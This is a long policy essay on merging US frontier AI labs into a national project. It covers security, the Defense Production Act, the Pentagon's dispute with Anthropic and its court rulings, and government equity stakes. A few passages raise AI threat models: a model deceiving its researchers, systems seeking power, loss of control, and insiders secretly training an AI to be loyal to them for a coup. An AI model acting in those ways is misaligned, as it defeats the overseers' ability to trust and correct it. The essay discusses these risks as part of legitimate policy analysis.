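Aschenbrenner thought security alone might require a government project. He doubted a private company could hold out against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. The government could vet and monitor the researchers and guard the data centres.

Merging the labs would also leave thieves with fewer targets. One reader of Forethought's essay used made-up figures to show why this might matter. A thief might have a 50% chance of stealing the model from a merged project. With three labs, the thief would have to divide the effort and might have only a 33% chance at each, but the chance of succeeding at least once would still be 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. For the three labs together to be as safe as the merged project, each would have to cut the thief's chance to about 21%.

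The calculation assumes that the labs' models are equally valuable and that break-ins are independent. If one lab is a year behind, stealing its model is less useful. If all three use the same faulty software, their risks are linked and the total is lower than 70%.

Hadshar and Davidson accept that a merged project would probably have better security, but think the labs may only need adequate security. They expect that Washington could secure between two and five projects against another state. A merger might also come with a large expansion, which would give spies more people to approach. Three labs with 100 employees each have 300 people in total, while a merged crash programme might have 1,000.

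A single site is also a target for sabotage. Harris and Harris report that everyone they asked agreed that nobody could hide such a project's energy use. Intelligence specialists told them that spreading the project over several states would make the links between sites too vulnerable. Harris and Harris also describe attacks costing about $20,000 that could shut down a multi-billion-dollar facility for six months, though the necessary protection costs only a few hundred thousand dollars. If the project lost its one secure site, it would have to stop or move to a less secure one. Private labs face sabotage too, but an attack on one would not stop all American frontier training.

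### Sharing staff, chips and mistakes

A lab that discovers a reliable way to control advanced AI may not want to tell its competitors, because the method could contain valuable trade secrets. In a merged project, every team could use it immediately. The project could also move chips from products to safety research without worrying about a rival's next release. This gives a merger an advantage over a duty to share safety research, which labs could interpret narrowly.

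But a merged project may repeat the same mistake everywhere. If its tests miss a fault, there would be no other American lab training similar models that might notice it. Hadshar and Davidson warn that fewer people would have both the skill and the incentive to expose bad practice. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving each approach to safety its own team, since nobody knows which will work. That would help, but the same leaders would still decide how many chips and people each team got.

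One LessWrong reader thought that fewer projects would be safer even if labs didn't rush. He compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn in which some balls mean disaster. If each project has a 5% chance of disaster, five independent projects have about a 23% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95⁵). He assumed that destruction is easier than defence, so one dangerous system could do more harm than several safe ones could prevent.

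Davidson replied that one good project could also save the rest. It might find a way to control AI, or produce convincing evidence that normal training methods create systems that seek power. He would rather have five labs, two of which solved the problem, than one lab with a two-in-five chance of solving it. He accepted that the balance might change once AI could design weapons that threatened the whole world.

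The urn comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a merger. Labs often use similar methods, so their risks are not independent, and a merged project would still train many models. The reader's argument is strongest if the project uses its freedom from competition to train fewer models and inspect each more carefully.

### The power to pause

If a lab finds that its newest model is deceiving researchers, it can stop training, but its competitors can continue. The head of a merged project could stop all American frontier training with one order. Another of Forethought's readers observed that a merger would also leave campaigners with fewer people to persuade.

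The committee in *AI 2027* has the power to order a pause but votes against one. Hadshar and Davidson think a government that had created a project to beat China might find a pause especially hard to explain. The government could also use regulation to pause several labs. One reader thought regulation strong enough to do this would amount to centralisation, but Davidson said he and Hadshar used the word only when a single project did all the pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

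A merged project might also be slow. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists Harris and Harris interviewed, including some in government, did not think the government would run it well day to day. Harris and Harris would limit officials to general supervision, security, control of the AI and the chain of command. Another of Forethought's readers pointed out that progress depends on thousands of small decisions about hiring, data and failed experiments, so a badly run project with ten times the money might achieve less than a good lab.

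John Wentworth, also replying to the essay, thought Hadshar and Davidson had missed the most important point, which was that a merger would probably slow AI down a great deal. Some readers compared this to nuclear fusion. One said progress in fusion had almost stopped after governments concentrated their money on one type of large reactor, the tokamak. Another blamed the slowdown on the materials and electronics of the time.

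Barnett and Scher compare a national project with three other possible futures. They rate the risk of losing control of AI, of criminals or terrorists misusing it, of war, and of a harmful regime becoming permanent ("lock-in").

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private labs with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
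| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

Barnett and Scher judge that moving from private labs to a national project would reduce misuse, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. They think it would increase the risks of war and lock-in, and that the risk of losing control would remain high. These risk ratings are their opinions, and they favour a halt instead.

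### Who would control the project

Both sides of this debate worry about concentrated power. Aschenbrenner feared that the head of a private lab might one day be able to overthrow the American government. He compared leaving that power in private hands to letting Elon Musk command nuclear weapons. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long limited the government's power, while the labs' own checks have been tested much less. He also suggested that the Senate confirm the project's senior officials.

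In March 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Futurism reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman had said he had long felt it might be better for the government to build AGI. He added that this did not seem very likely on the current course. Casey Newton, a technology journalist, did not think Altman wanted nationalization, at least for now. The remark also doesn't show that Altman wants the labs to merge.

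Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would probably concentrate power further. The project would have more resources than any separate lab, and no Western competitor could match its systems. It would also have less reason to sell its best models cheaply, so other companies and the public would fall further behind. It would work more closely with the White House, because a president could give one project more attention than each of five.

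Hadshar and Davidson's worst case is a coup. A few people might secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, for example by making it give advice that favours them. If there were several labs, rivals might discover this or have systems strong enough to resist, but a single project could leave the conspirators in control of the only advanced AI in the West. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralising AGI is "probably net bad", though they stress that they are very uncertain.

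To reduce the danger, the government could make the project sell access to its models through many companies and forbid it from lobbying or buying media companies. A LessWrong user went further and proposed a ["Pre-Training Project"](#) that would do the costly first stage of training and test the resulting models for safety, while more than five companies adapted and sold them.

Hadshar and Davidson point out that a company shares its technology because it needs customers, while a monopoly project would share only because a rule required it to. Its leaders might ignore the rule once the project was powerful enough.

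Harris and Harris favour controls like those on nuclear weapons, with several people approving important decisions. They also want the overseers to talk to researchers directly, so that the project's leaders can't filter what they hear. They warn that without strong oversight, a political appointee with a four-year term could have more power than any leader in history. In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee gains that much power and happens to use it fairly well.

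Other readers thought Forethought's worry about power was misplaced, because if the AI escapes control, it hardly matters who was supposed to be in charge. One objected that AI is like other weapons of mass destruction, which nobody wants more countries or companies to have. Davidson later became more worried about racing, and in 2025 he thought two projects were probably better than one or six. Having two would keep a rival in place while removing some of the competition, but two labs could also collude more easily than six.

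Forethought has since looked beyond the United States. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers whether several governments should build AGI together. *AGI and World Government* discusses how the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice if AI then improved fast enough. In that case, American checks and balances would at best protect only Americans, and most of the people under the project's power would have no vote.

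### Facts and values

Several of these disagreements are about facts, even if the evidence is poor. One is whether China would speed up after an American merger. Another is whether Washington can protect three labs as well as one, which security experts could test by helping the labs improve their defenses and then trying to break in. Researchers could also check whether models from different labs share the same faults, which would show how much independent checking the country would lose in a merger.

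Other disagreements would remain even if everyone accepted the same facts. If a merger delayed AGI by a year, someone who mainly feared a Chinese victory would see the delay as a drawback, while someone who mainly feared losing control of AI might welcome it. People also differ over how much risk of dictatorship at home they would accept to reduce the risk of defeat abroad. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues do. A reader who shared their values but put the chance at 50% could prefer a merger if it made AI easier to control.

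Trust in the government involves both facts and values. Aschenbrenner wanted a government project whichever party was in office. One of Forethought's readers thought it would be a disaster under Donald Trump, because he would appoint someone who didn't understand the dangers. Another suggested that outsiders focus less on whether to merge the labs, which the president and a few advisers would decide, and more on how a merged project should work, because lower-level officials would settle those details and might listen to them.

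## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Aschenbrenner never explained what officials would do if a lab refused to merge. Hastings-Woodhouse and *AI 2027* both cite the Defense Production Act (DPA) as an option in that case. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, but he acted under procurement laws instead, so the dispute did not settle how much power the Act gives the government over an AI lab. The Act's text and some older cases indicate fairly clearly that a president could not use it to merge two labs, though he could probably use it to direct a great deal of computing power to one project.

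### What the Act allows

Congress passed the Act in 1950, in the first months of the Korean War. Only three of its original seven titles, or parts, survive. According to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, Congress dropped the powers to cap prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit in 1953. It also let Title II expire, ending the president's power under the Act to requisition property. Of the powers lost, that one would be the most useful to a government that wanted to merge labs against their will.

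Section 101, in Title I of the Act, lets the president require a company to accept a defence contract and perform it before its other work, if it is capable of doing so. Orders rated DX get the highest priority. He can also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks the national defence requires. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include energy, space and homeland security. Recent presidents have used its powers for the Covid-19 pandemic, clean energy and mining, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

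Suppose a cloud company has 500,000 processors. If it receives a priority order for 100,000, it must serve that customer first, but it can rent out the other 400,000 as it likes. With an allocation order, officials could make it reserve 300,000 for defence work before anyone had signed a contract, or limit how many it rented out for commercial training runs.

Before the president can use allocation to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence. He must also find that he cannot otherwise meet defence needs without serious disruption and hardship for ordinary buyers. AI chips might qualify during a shortage, and courts would probably defer to his judgment. The Pentagon issues hundreds of thousands of priority-rated orders a year, but officials have rarely used allocation since the 1950s. One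 exception came in April 2020, when FEMA, the federal emergency agency, used it to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

Anyone who wilfully disobeys a Title I order risks a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but executives might worry about prison. The government can also ask a court to enforce the order.

Congress later brought energy under Title I by classifying it as a strategic and critical material (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In December 2026 the Interior Department issued its own rules for compulsory energy orders, according to Headwaters Wire's *Interior issues interim rule setting Defense Production Act energy priority procedures* (2026). Because data centres use so much electricity, officials could in principle use energy orders to help one AI project or hold back its rivals without controlling the supply of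 chips.

Title III lets the government lend to companies, guarantee their loans, and buy their products or promise to buy them in future. In October 2026 the Trump administration announced up to $150 million of Title III funding for oil refineries, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). That is less than a thousandth of what Anthropic has committed to pay Google and Amazon for computing. If Congress provided much more money, officials could build data centres for a favoured project, but any lab could turn the offer down.

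Title VII contains two powers that matter for AI. Section 705 lets the president demand information and inspect records and property when needed to carry out the Act. President Biden relied on it in an October 2023 order that made companies report very large training runs (more than 10²⁶ operations). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Section 708 lets competing companies make "voluntary agreements" to help with national defence, and protects them from antitrust suits over what they do under those agreements.

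An inspector using section 705 could probably ask how many chips a lab has and read its training logs. Copying the weights for a competitor would go well beyond inspection. The section also restricts the disclosure of confidential information, but the president can lift that restriction if he decides that secrecy would harm national defence. Government lawyers might try to rely on this exception, but even if they succeeded, the government would get only information about a lab, or at most a copy of its files, and the lab would carry on as before.

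### How long the powers last

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least 53 renewals since 1950 and two recent lapses, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress extended the Act to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026).

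The Act's main powers are currently in force until December 11, 2026. Congress set that date in section 2004 of a stopgap spending bill (Congressional Record, 2026), which Trump signed on September 2, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority*.

Members of Congress have proposed longer extensions. The DPA Modernization Act would add five years and amend all three surviving titles. Palmer's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would keep the current law until September 2031. But Congress also has to deal with government funding, roads and farm programmes by December 11. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes another round of temporary extensions as one likely outcome.

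If the Act lapsed, companies would still have to perform their existing priority-rated contracts, but agencies could not issue new ones, according to Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The law firm thinks agencies could arguably still place new orders under some of the existing contracts. The president would lose his power to allocate chips. Section 708 is one of four sections that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so the labs could still pool their work under government supervision.

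### The terms Anthropic refused

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier lab to put its models on classified government networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon used Claude under a policy that Anthropic had written for government customers. In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that Claude be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

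Anthropic considered Claude unready for those two uses. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* explains that the Pentagon thought that it, rather than Anthropic, should judge what its tools could safely do.

In the last week of February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until that Friday to accept his terms. He threatened to cancel the contract, to declare the company a "supply chain risk", or to invoke the DPA and compel it to supply Claude on those terms. Amodei refused and pointed out that two of the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

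Hegseth could have meant two different things by invoking the Act. He might have meant to order Anthropic to keep supplying the same Claude, but without the contract's two limits. Under the government's rules for rated orders, a company can reject a customer who won't meet its "regularly established terms of sale or payment". Anthropic could have argued that its usage limits were such terms. The Pentagon could reasonably have replied that the phrase covers only matters like price and delivery.

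Or he might have ordered Anthropic to train a new Claude that would do what the existing one refused to. The same rules let a company reject an order for a product or service it doesn't provide, so Anthropic would have had a better defence, and probably a free-speech argument as well. An order to hand the model to a competitor would have gone further than either of these orders.

The deadline passed on February 27. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and he and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk. Within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks. Hegseth could break with Anthropic because another American lab was ready to replace it. If the government had already merged the labs, he could not have replaced an uncooperative supplier, although he might have had the authority to overrule it.

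### The rulings in California and Washington

On March 3 Hegseth made the formal decision. The Pentagon gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department. It relied on two laws, one on defence purchasing and one on government technology, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court, Judge Rita Lin | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, three judges |
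| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Whose conduct creates the risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| First ruling | March 26: for Anthropic, temporarily | April 8: for the Pentagon, temporarily |
| Main ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the Pentagon, 2–1 |

Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a law about adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems did not cover a company openly enforcing the terms of its contract. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's evidence that Anthropic posed such a threat "slim". She also found that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to The Vanguard USA.

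The judges in Washington were more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April they refused to suspend the designation but agreed to decide the case quickly. They weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's need to choose its AI suppliers during a war, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported.

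Their decision in September depended on the word "manipulate". The technology law covers the risk that any person might "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought they were irrelevant under this law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

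Every AI lab trains its models to refuse some requests, so if the ruling stands, the Pentagon could threaten any lab with the same label. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its request for a rehearing by the full court, saying the judges have turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could apply to every government contractor. The government replied on November 18 that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

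Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because in three major cases since 2018 it reversed rulings that had favoured the president's side. Three cases are a small sample, and most requests for full-court review fail. The litigation was ongoing in mid-November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

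The label lets the Pentagon stop buying from a lab and make its contractors do the same for defence work, but it does not let the Pentagon take anything the lab owns. It also did not make Anthropic give in. The company listed its shares in November at a value of about $1.1 trillion while the Washington ruling stood against it. A smaller lab that earned most of its revenue from defence contracts would find it much harder to resist.

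### One order, followed through

Suppose the president orders lab A to give lab B its model weights and all its training chips, so that B can run a single national project. Lab A refuses and goes to court.

Getting lab A's weights to lab B would be the government's hardest problem. A lab normally sells access to its model and keeps the weights. Under the rules for rated orders, a company can turn down an order for something it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. It can also turn down an order from another business that makes the same product, so lab A could refuse an order from lab B. The government would have to buy the weights itself and pass them on, and lab A could still object that it had never sold them.

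An allocation order might work better, because the Act defines "materials" to include products and technical information about how to use them. Government lawyers would argue that weights fit this definition and that the president can allocate them as he thinks necessary. Lab A would answer that allocating means dividing a supply among buyers. If the word also covered confiscation, Congress would not have needed a separate title on requisitioning property, and letting that title expire would have changed little.

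Lab A has the better argument, I think most courts would find.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that a law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not let him impose tariffs. The same caution would count against reading "allocate" to include a power to confiscate. But judges disagree about how broadly to read such laws, and a court that read "allocate" as broadly as the Washington majority read "manipulate" might side with the president, especially in wartime.

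The chips would be easier to get than the weights, particularly if lab A rents its chips. The government could send its order to the cloud company, which already sells computing time to anyone who pays. That order would come before lab A's, and lab A could not easily sue the cloud company for breach of contract, because section 707 of the Act protects companies from damages when they obey an order.

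In January 2001 the government used the Act, together with another law, to make gas suppliers keep selling to Pacific Gas and Electric, a Californian utility close to bankruptcy. The precedent is partial because the utility had to pay for the gas, the orders lasted only weeks, and the suppliers kept their wells and pipelines. The Act would be harder to use on a lab that owns its data centres than on one that rents them, because officials would have to allocate a facility that its owner was using for its own work.

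### What *Youngstown* adds

If the Act did not authorise the order, the president might claim that his own constitutional powers did. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman feared that a strike would cut off steel for weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer left the companies' presidents in charge but told them to run the mills for the government. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against Truman six to three.

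Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from Congress or the Constitution, and had neither. The DPA still contained its requisition title, but Truman's lawyers admitted he had not used it and called its procedure too slow. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has been more influential. He thought a president's power was greatest when Congress had authorised an action, uncertain when Congress had been silent, and weakest when Congress was opposed.

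Lab A would say that its case belongs in Jackson's weakest category, because Congress once gave presidents a power to requisition property and then let it expire. The government would say that the case belongs in the strongest category, because Congress still allows the president to allocate materials and facilities. The dispute therefore depends on the meaning of "allocate". A president who lost on that point would be in a weaker position than Truman, who could point to a requisition law then in force.

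One old seizure law still in force, section 18 of the Military Selective Service Act, passed in 1948, lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for military goods. Congress must have authorized the goods exclusively for the armed forces or for nuclear weapons work, and the government must pay fair compensation. Officials could try this on a lab that refused to build a military model, but they would have to persuade a court that a law about "articles or materials" covers training an AI. If they won, they would have nationalized that one lab, but they would still need some other authority to combine it with another.

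### Compensation and resignations

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Even a lawful seizure could therefore be very expensive, and paying would not make an unauthorised one lawful. The Supreme Court decided in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, and a lab's unpublished weights would probably qualify.

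Lab A could claim compensation for more than the cost of training its model, since lab B could use the weights to win lab A's customers. During the Second World War, the army took over the Kimball Laundry in Omaha for several years, and the owners had no other plant where they could serve their regular customers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the government owed them some compensation for the lost business as well as for the building and machines. An AI lab could make a similar claim for much more money.

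Rented chips might cost the government much less because of a 1923 Supreme Court decision. During the First World War, a company called Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate cheaply, but the government took the steelmaker's whole output. The Court decided that Omnia was owed nothing, since the government had only prevented the contract from being carried out. But in 1931 the Court held that the government had to pay International Paper, which had lost its right to water at Niagara Falls when the government took over the power supply there, because the government had taken the water right itself.

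Lawyers for a lab with a long lease on a particular data centre would say the lab is like International Paper, while the government would say that a lab that only buys cloud computing is like Omnia. Much would depend on how the lab had written its contracts.

The order also could not transfer lab A's staff to lab B. Section 101 excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, which does not enforce most agreements not to join a competitor. Their researchers could go to a start-up, a university or another country, as long as they kept their old employer's secrets and obeyed export rules. Lab B might therefore get a copy of a model that would be out of date within months, without many of the people who knew how to build the next one.

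### The routes closest to a merger

Allocating computing power to one project is the strongest action a president could plausibly take under the Act without a lab's consent. The president would need a contract with the favoured lab, findings that chips were scarce, and orders to their suppliers. The result would be the de facto ban on training outside the project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes.

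Even this plan has legal weaknesses. Under the government's rules, allocation is a last resort for cases where priority orders are not enough. If the favoured lab needed 200,000 chips and officials took a million, its rivals could argue that the real purpose was to shut them down. They could also wait for Congress to let the power expire.

A voluntary agreement would come closer to an actual merger, because it could bring staff and methods together as well as chips. Section 708 sets out a careful procedure:

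1. The president, or an official acting for him, finds that conditions may directly threaten national defence or preparations for it.
2. The responsible agency consults the companies and develops an agreement with them. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforce antitrust law, monitor the work.
3. The attorney general finds that the government could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with less harm to competition.
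4. The agreement takes effect for up to five years, and the companies gain a defence against antitrust suits over what they do to carry it out.

The government has used the procedure for decades to arrange wartime shipping. Shipping companies promise vessels in advance and otherwise run their own businesses. In June 2026 Trump invoked the procedure for weapons makers after munitions shortages during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reports that the aim was to let weapons makers work together in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid, and that the arrangement took nine months to prepare.

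AI labs could begin in the same way, by sharing security methods or test results. This would remove much of the antitrust risk that worried them when they cooperated on safety in September 2026. A single joint training run under one management would amount to a merger, and antitrust lawyers would probably disagree about whether section 708 could protect such a permanent arrangement. The attorney general would have to explain why sharing research, or a few chips, would not be enough.

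Any lab could also refuse to join, or join and later leave. A determined government might respond by combining the two powers. It could reserve scarce chips for the joint project and make other labs wait, which would give each lab a strong reason to sign. A lab that held out could argue in court that the agreement was not voluntary because refusing it meant losing the chips it needed to survive.

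### What Congress would have to add

The president would need a new law to merge labs that refused. Congress could revive the power to requisition property, or pass an AI-specific law that transferred the labs' weights, data centres and contracts to one organisation. Congress would also have to put someone in charge, fund compensation, and decide whether private companies could still train frontier models. If it didn't settle the last question, the labs' former researchers could start new labs with new investors.

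Congress did something similar in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which gave the government ownership of nuclear material and almost all the plants that produced it, and put a new civilian commission in control. But the government had already paid for those plants, and no private companies were selling nuclear power to the public, so Congress could take control without buying out an industry or cutting off its customers.

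## Washington's shares, accord and many national champions

Congress has not passed the kind of law a forced merger would need. Since 2025 the Trump administration has bought shares in technology companies, talked about taking shares in AI labs, collected promises from the labs and promoted a long list of companies to foreign buyers. Some of these steps bring the labs closer to the government, but none puts two labs under common control.

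### Intel as the model

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, in effect turning $8.9 billion of subsidies into shares. It paid $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. Intel had already won most of the money as grants for building American chip factories but had not yet received it. The rest came from a programme for making secure military chips.

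The shares give the government little say in how Intel is run. The government has no seat on the board and has to vote with the board on most matters. It also received an option to buy another 5%, which it can use only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business, the factories that make chips for other companies. This makes it more expensive for Intel to sell the factories, which helps keep Intel as one company.

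The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the administration has stakes of some kind in roughly 20 companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). These companies include GlobalFoundries, which competes with Intel to make chips for other companies. Washington has shares in both but has not merged them.

Some of the 20 stakes are golden shares. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in June 2025, the American government got a golden share with a veto over moving the headquarters and closing some plants. A golden share in each AI lab might let a president block a sale or a merger, but it would not let him order one, because a veto only stops what somebody else has proposed.

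### Talk of shares in the labs

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and described this as "a partnership in this revolution."

Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a much larger plan three days earlier. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, and Americans would get dividends, votes and seats on the companies' boards. Unless Congress passes the bill before the new Congress meets in January, Sanders will have to reintroduce it.

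The fund's stake would depend on how the companies paid the tax. If a company has 100 shares and its owners hand over 50, the fund owns half the company. If the company instead issues 50 new shares to the fund, the fund owns only a third of the resulting 150. The company would have to issue 100 new shares to give the fund half. Even with half the shares, the fund might not control Anthropic unless the law also changed the voting rules, because the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes.

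Lichtenberg reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials well before Sanders announced his bill. In April Altman had also published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI. The 5% figure comes from the reported talks that Kalash cites, and Lichtenberg gives no percentage for Altman's pitch. The figure is best read as a possible size for the stake, since no price or voting terms are known.

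A stake in OpenAI alone would do more to reduce the number of labs than equal stakes in all of them. If the Treasury owned part of OpenAI but none of Anthropic, it would make money whenever officials gave OpenAI a contract or a faster permit. Over several years, such favours could turn OpenAI into a single champion even if nobody ordered a merger. If the Treasury owned 5% of every lab, it would have much less reason to favour one.

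Equal stakes have a different drawback. Suppose a public fund owns half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic, and OpenAI can spend $1 billion to win business worth $3 billion in profit, all of it from Anthropic. OpenAI gains $2 billion, half of which belongs to the fund. But the fund also loses $1.5 billion on its Anthropic shares, so it would rather OpenAI didn't try. Economists call this the common ownership problem. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018) estimated that shared investors had raised American air fares by 3% to 7%, but other economists reworked the data and found no such effect.

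A fund with votes and board seats could act on that preference for less competition, while a passive shareholder like the government at Intel mostly could not. People who worry about labs racing each other might welcome a large owner with that preference. They would get part of the benefit they expect from a merger, and the labs would still have separate staff and models.

### What the shares would cost

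OpenAI is unlisted, so the nearest substitute for a market price is the valuation of about $1.4 trillion at which it was trying to raise money in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion when it listed in November.

| Share bought | OpenAI | Anthropic | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
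| 5% | $70 billion | $55 billion | $125 billion |
| 50% | $700 billion | $550 billion | $1.25 trillion |
| All, at these valuations | $1.4 trillion | $1.1 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| All, with a 30% premium | $1.82 trillion | $1.43 trillion | $3.25 trillion |

The last row includes a premium because buyers usually have to pay more than the market price to get a whole company. Even without the premium, both labs together would cost more than the roughly $1.8 trillion the federal government spent on all discretionary programmes, including defence, in 2025. If the Treasury borrowed the $2.5 trillion at 4%, it would pay $100 billion a year in interest.

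Buying 5% of both labs would cost a twentieth of that, or $5 billion a year in interest. The $125 billion purchase price is about 14 times what the government paid for its Intel shares and about five times NASA's yearly budget. If the labs gave the government the shares, perhaps in return for permits or goodwill, the Treasury would pay nothing and the existing shareholders would bear the cost.

In theory, Sanders's tax also avoids the purchase price. But shareholders would probably argue in court that taking half the stock of a few companies is a seizure, even if Congress calls it a tax. If they won, the public would owe them compensation, which could be as much as the $1.25 trillion in the table for these two labs.

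The government would get valuable assets for its money and could profit if they rose in price, but it might also lose a great deal. Lichtenberg cites internal OpenAI projections of $44 billion in losses between 2023 and 2029, including $14 billion in 2026. A shareholder with 5% can refuse to put in more money, but a sole owner has to cover the losses or let the lab shrink. The sole owner would also inherit Anthropic's long computing contracts with Google and Amazon.

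Buying the labs outright could also weaken them, because many of their researchers own shares. A buyout would make these researchers rich and remove one of their main financial reasons to stay, so the government would have to design new rewards before it bought the shares.

### Labs inside larger companies

Nobody can buy shares in Google DeepMind, because its parent, Alphabet, has never issued any to the public. Alphabet's market value passed $4 trillion in January 2026. At that price, a 5% stake in Alphabet would cost $200 billion, more than 5% stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost together. Most of the money would pay for a share of Google's search engine, YouTube and other businesses that a government AI project does not need.

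Meta's lab and xAI are also parts of larger companies. xAI had been part of SpaceX for four months when Trump mentioned a stake in it, so the government would have had to buy into the rocket and satellite businesses too. A stake in either parent company would have given the government little influence, because Musk holds most of SpaceX's votes and Zuckerberg holds most of Meta's.

To buy only the labs, the government would first have to split them from their parent companies. For DeepMind, Alphabet would transfer the researchers, model weights, patents and contracts to a new company. The chips would be harder to divide, because Google uses the same data centres for search, cloud customers and training Gemini. The new company would have to rent computing power from its old parent, at least for some years. Google would want a licence to keep using Gemini in its own products, and the two sides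 would have to agree on the lab's value without a share price to refer to.

Separating an AI lab from its parent company could take a long time. AT&T agreed in January 1982 to give up its local telephone companies and did not complete the split until January 1984, although those companies already had their own networks and customers. An AI lab might fall well behind in two years. It would also lose the advertising or other income that now pays for its training, and the government would have to replace that money. OpenAI and Anthropic are not part of larger companies, so they would be by far the easiest labs to put under public ownership, but a project limited to them would leave out three other American labs.

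### The arguments over public ownership

Sanders's case is mainly about who gets the money. According to Lichtenberg, he argued in the New York Times that everyone should benefit from the wealth AI creates. His bill would also give the public votes and board seats, which dividends alone would not require, so the public would help govern companies whose products may replace many of its jobs.

In *How public AI can strengthen democracy* (2024), security expert Bruce Schneier, data scientist Nathan Sanders and Norman Eisen call for a public body to build and run AI models. People could see how the body trained its models and have a say in decisions that companies now make privately, such as how to treat copyrighted work. They compare the idea to a public option in health insurance, which competes with private insurers, so a country would keep its private labs and gain a public one.

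A public lab would avoid most of the purchase costs above, but it would have to compete with some of the richest companies in the world for staff and chips. If it could afford only a modest model, that model might be useful to schools and government offices but have little effect on the frontier.

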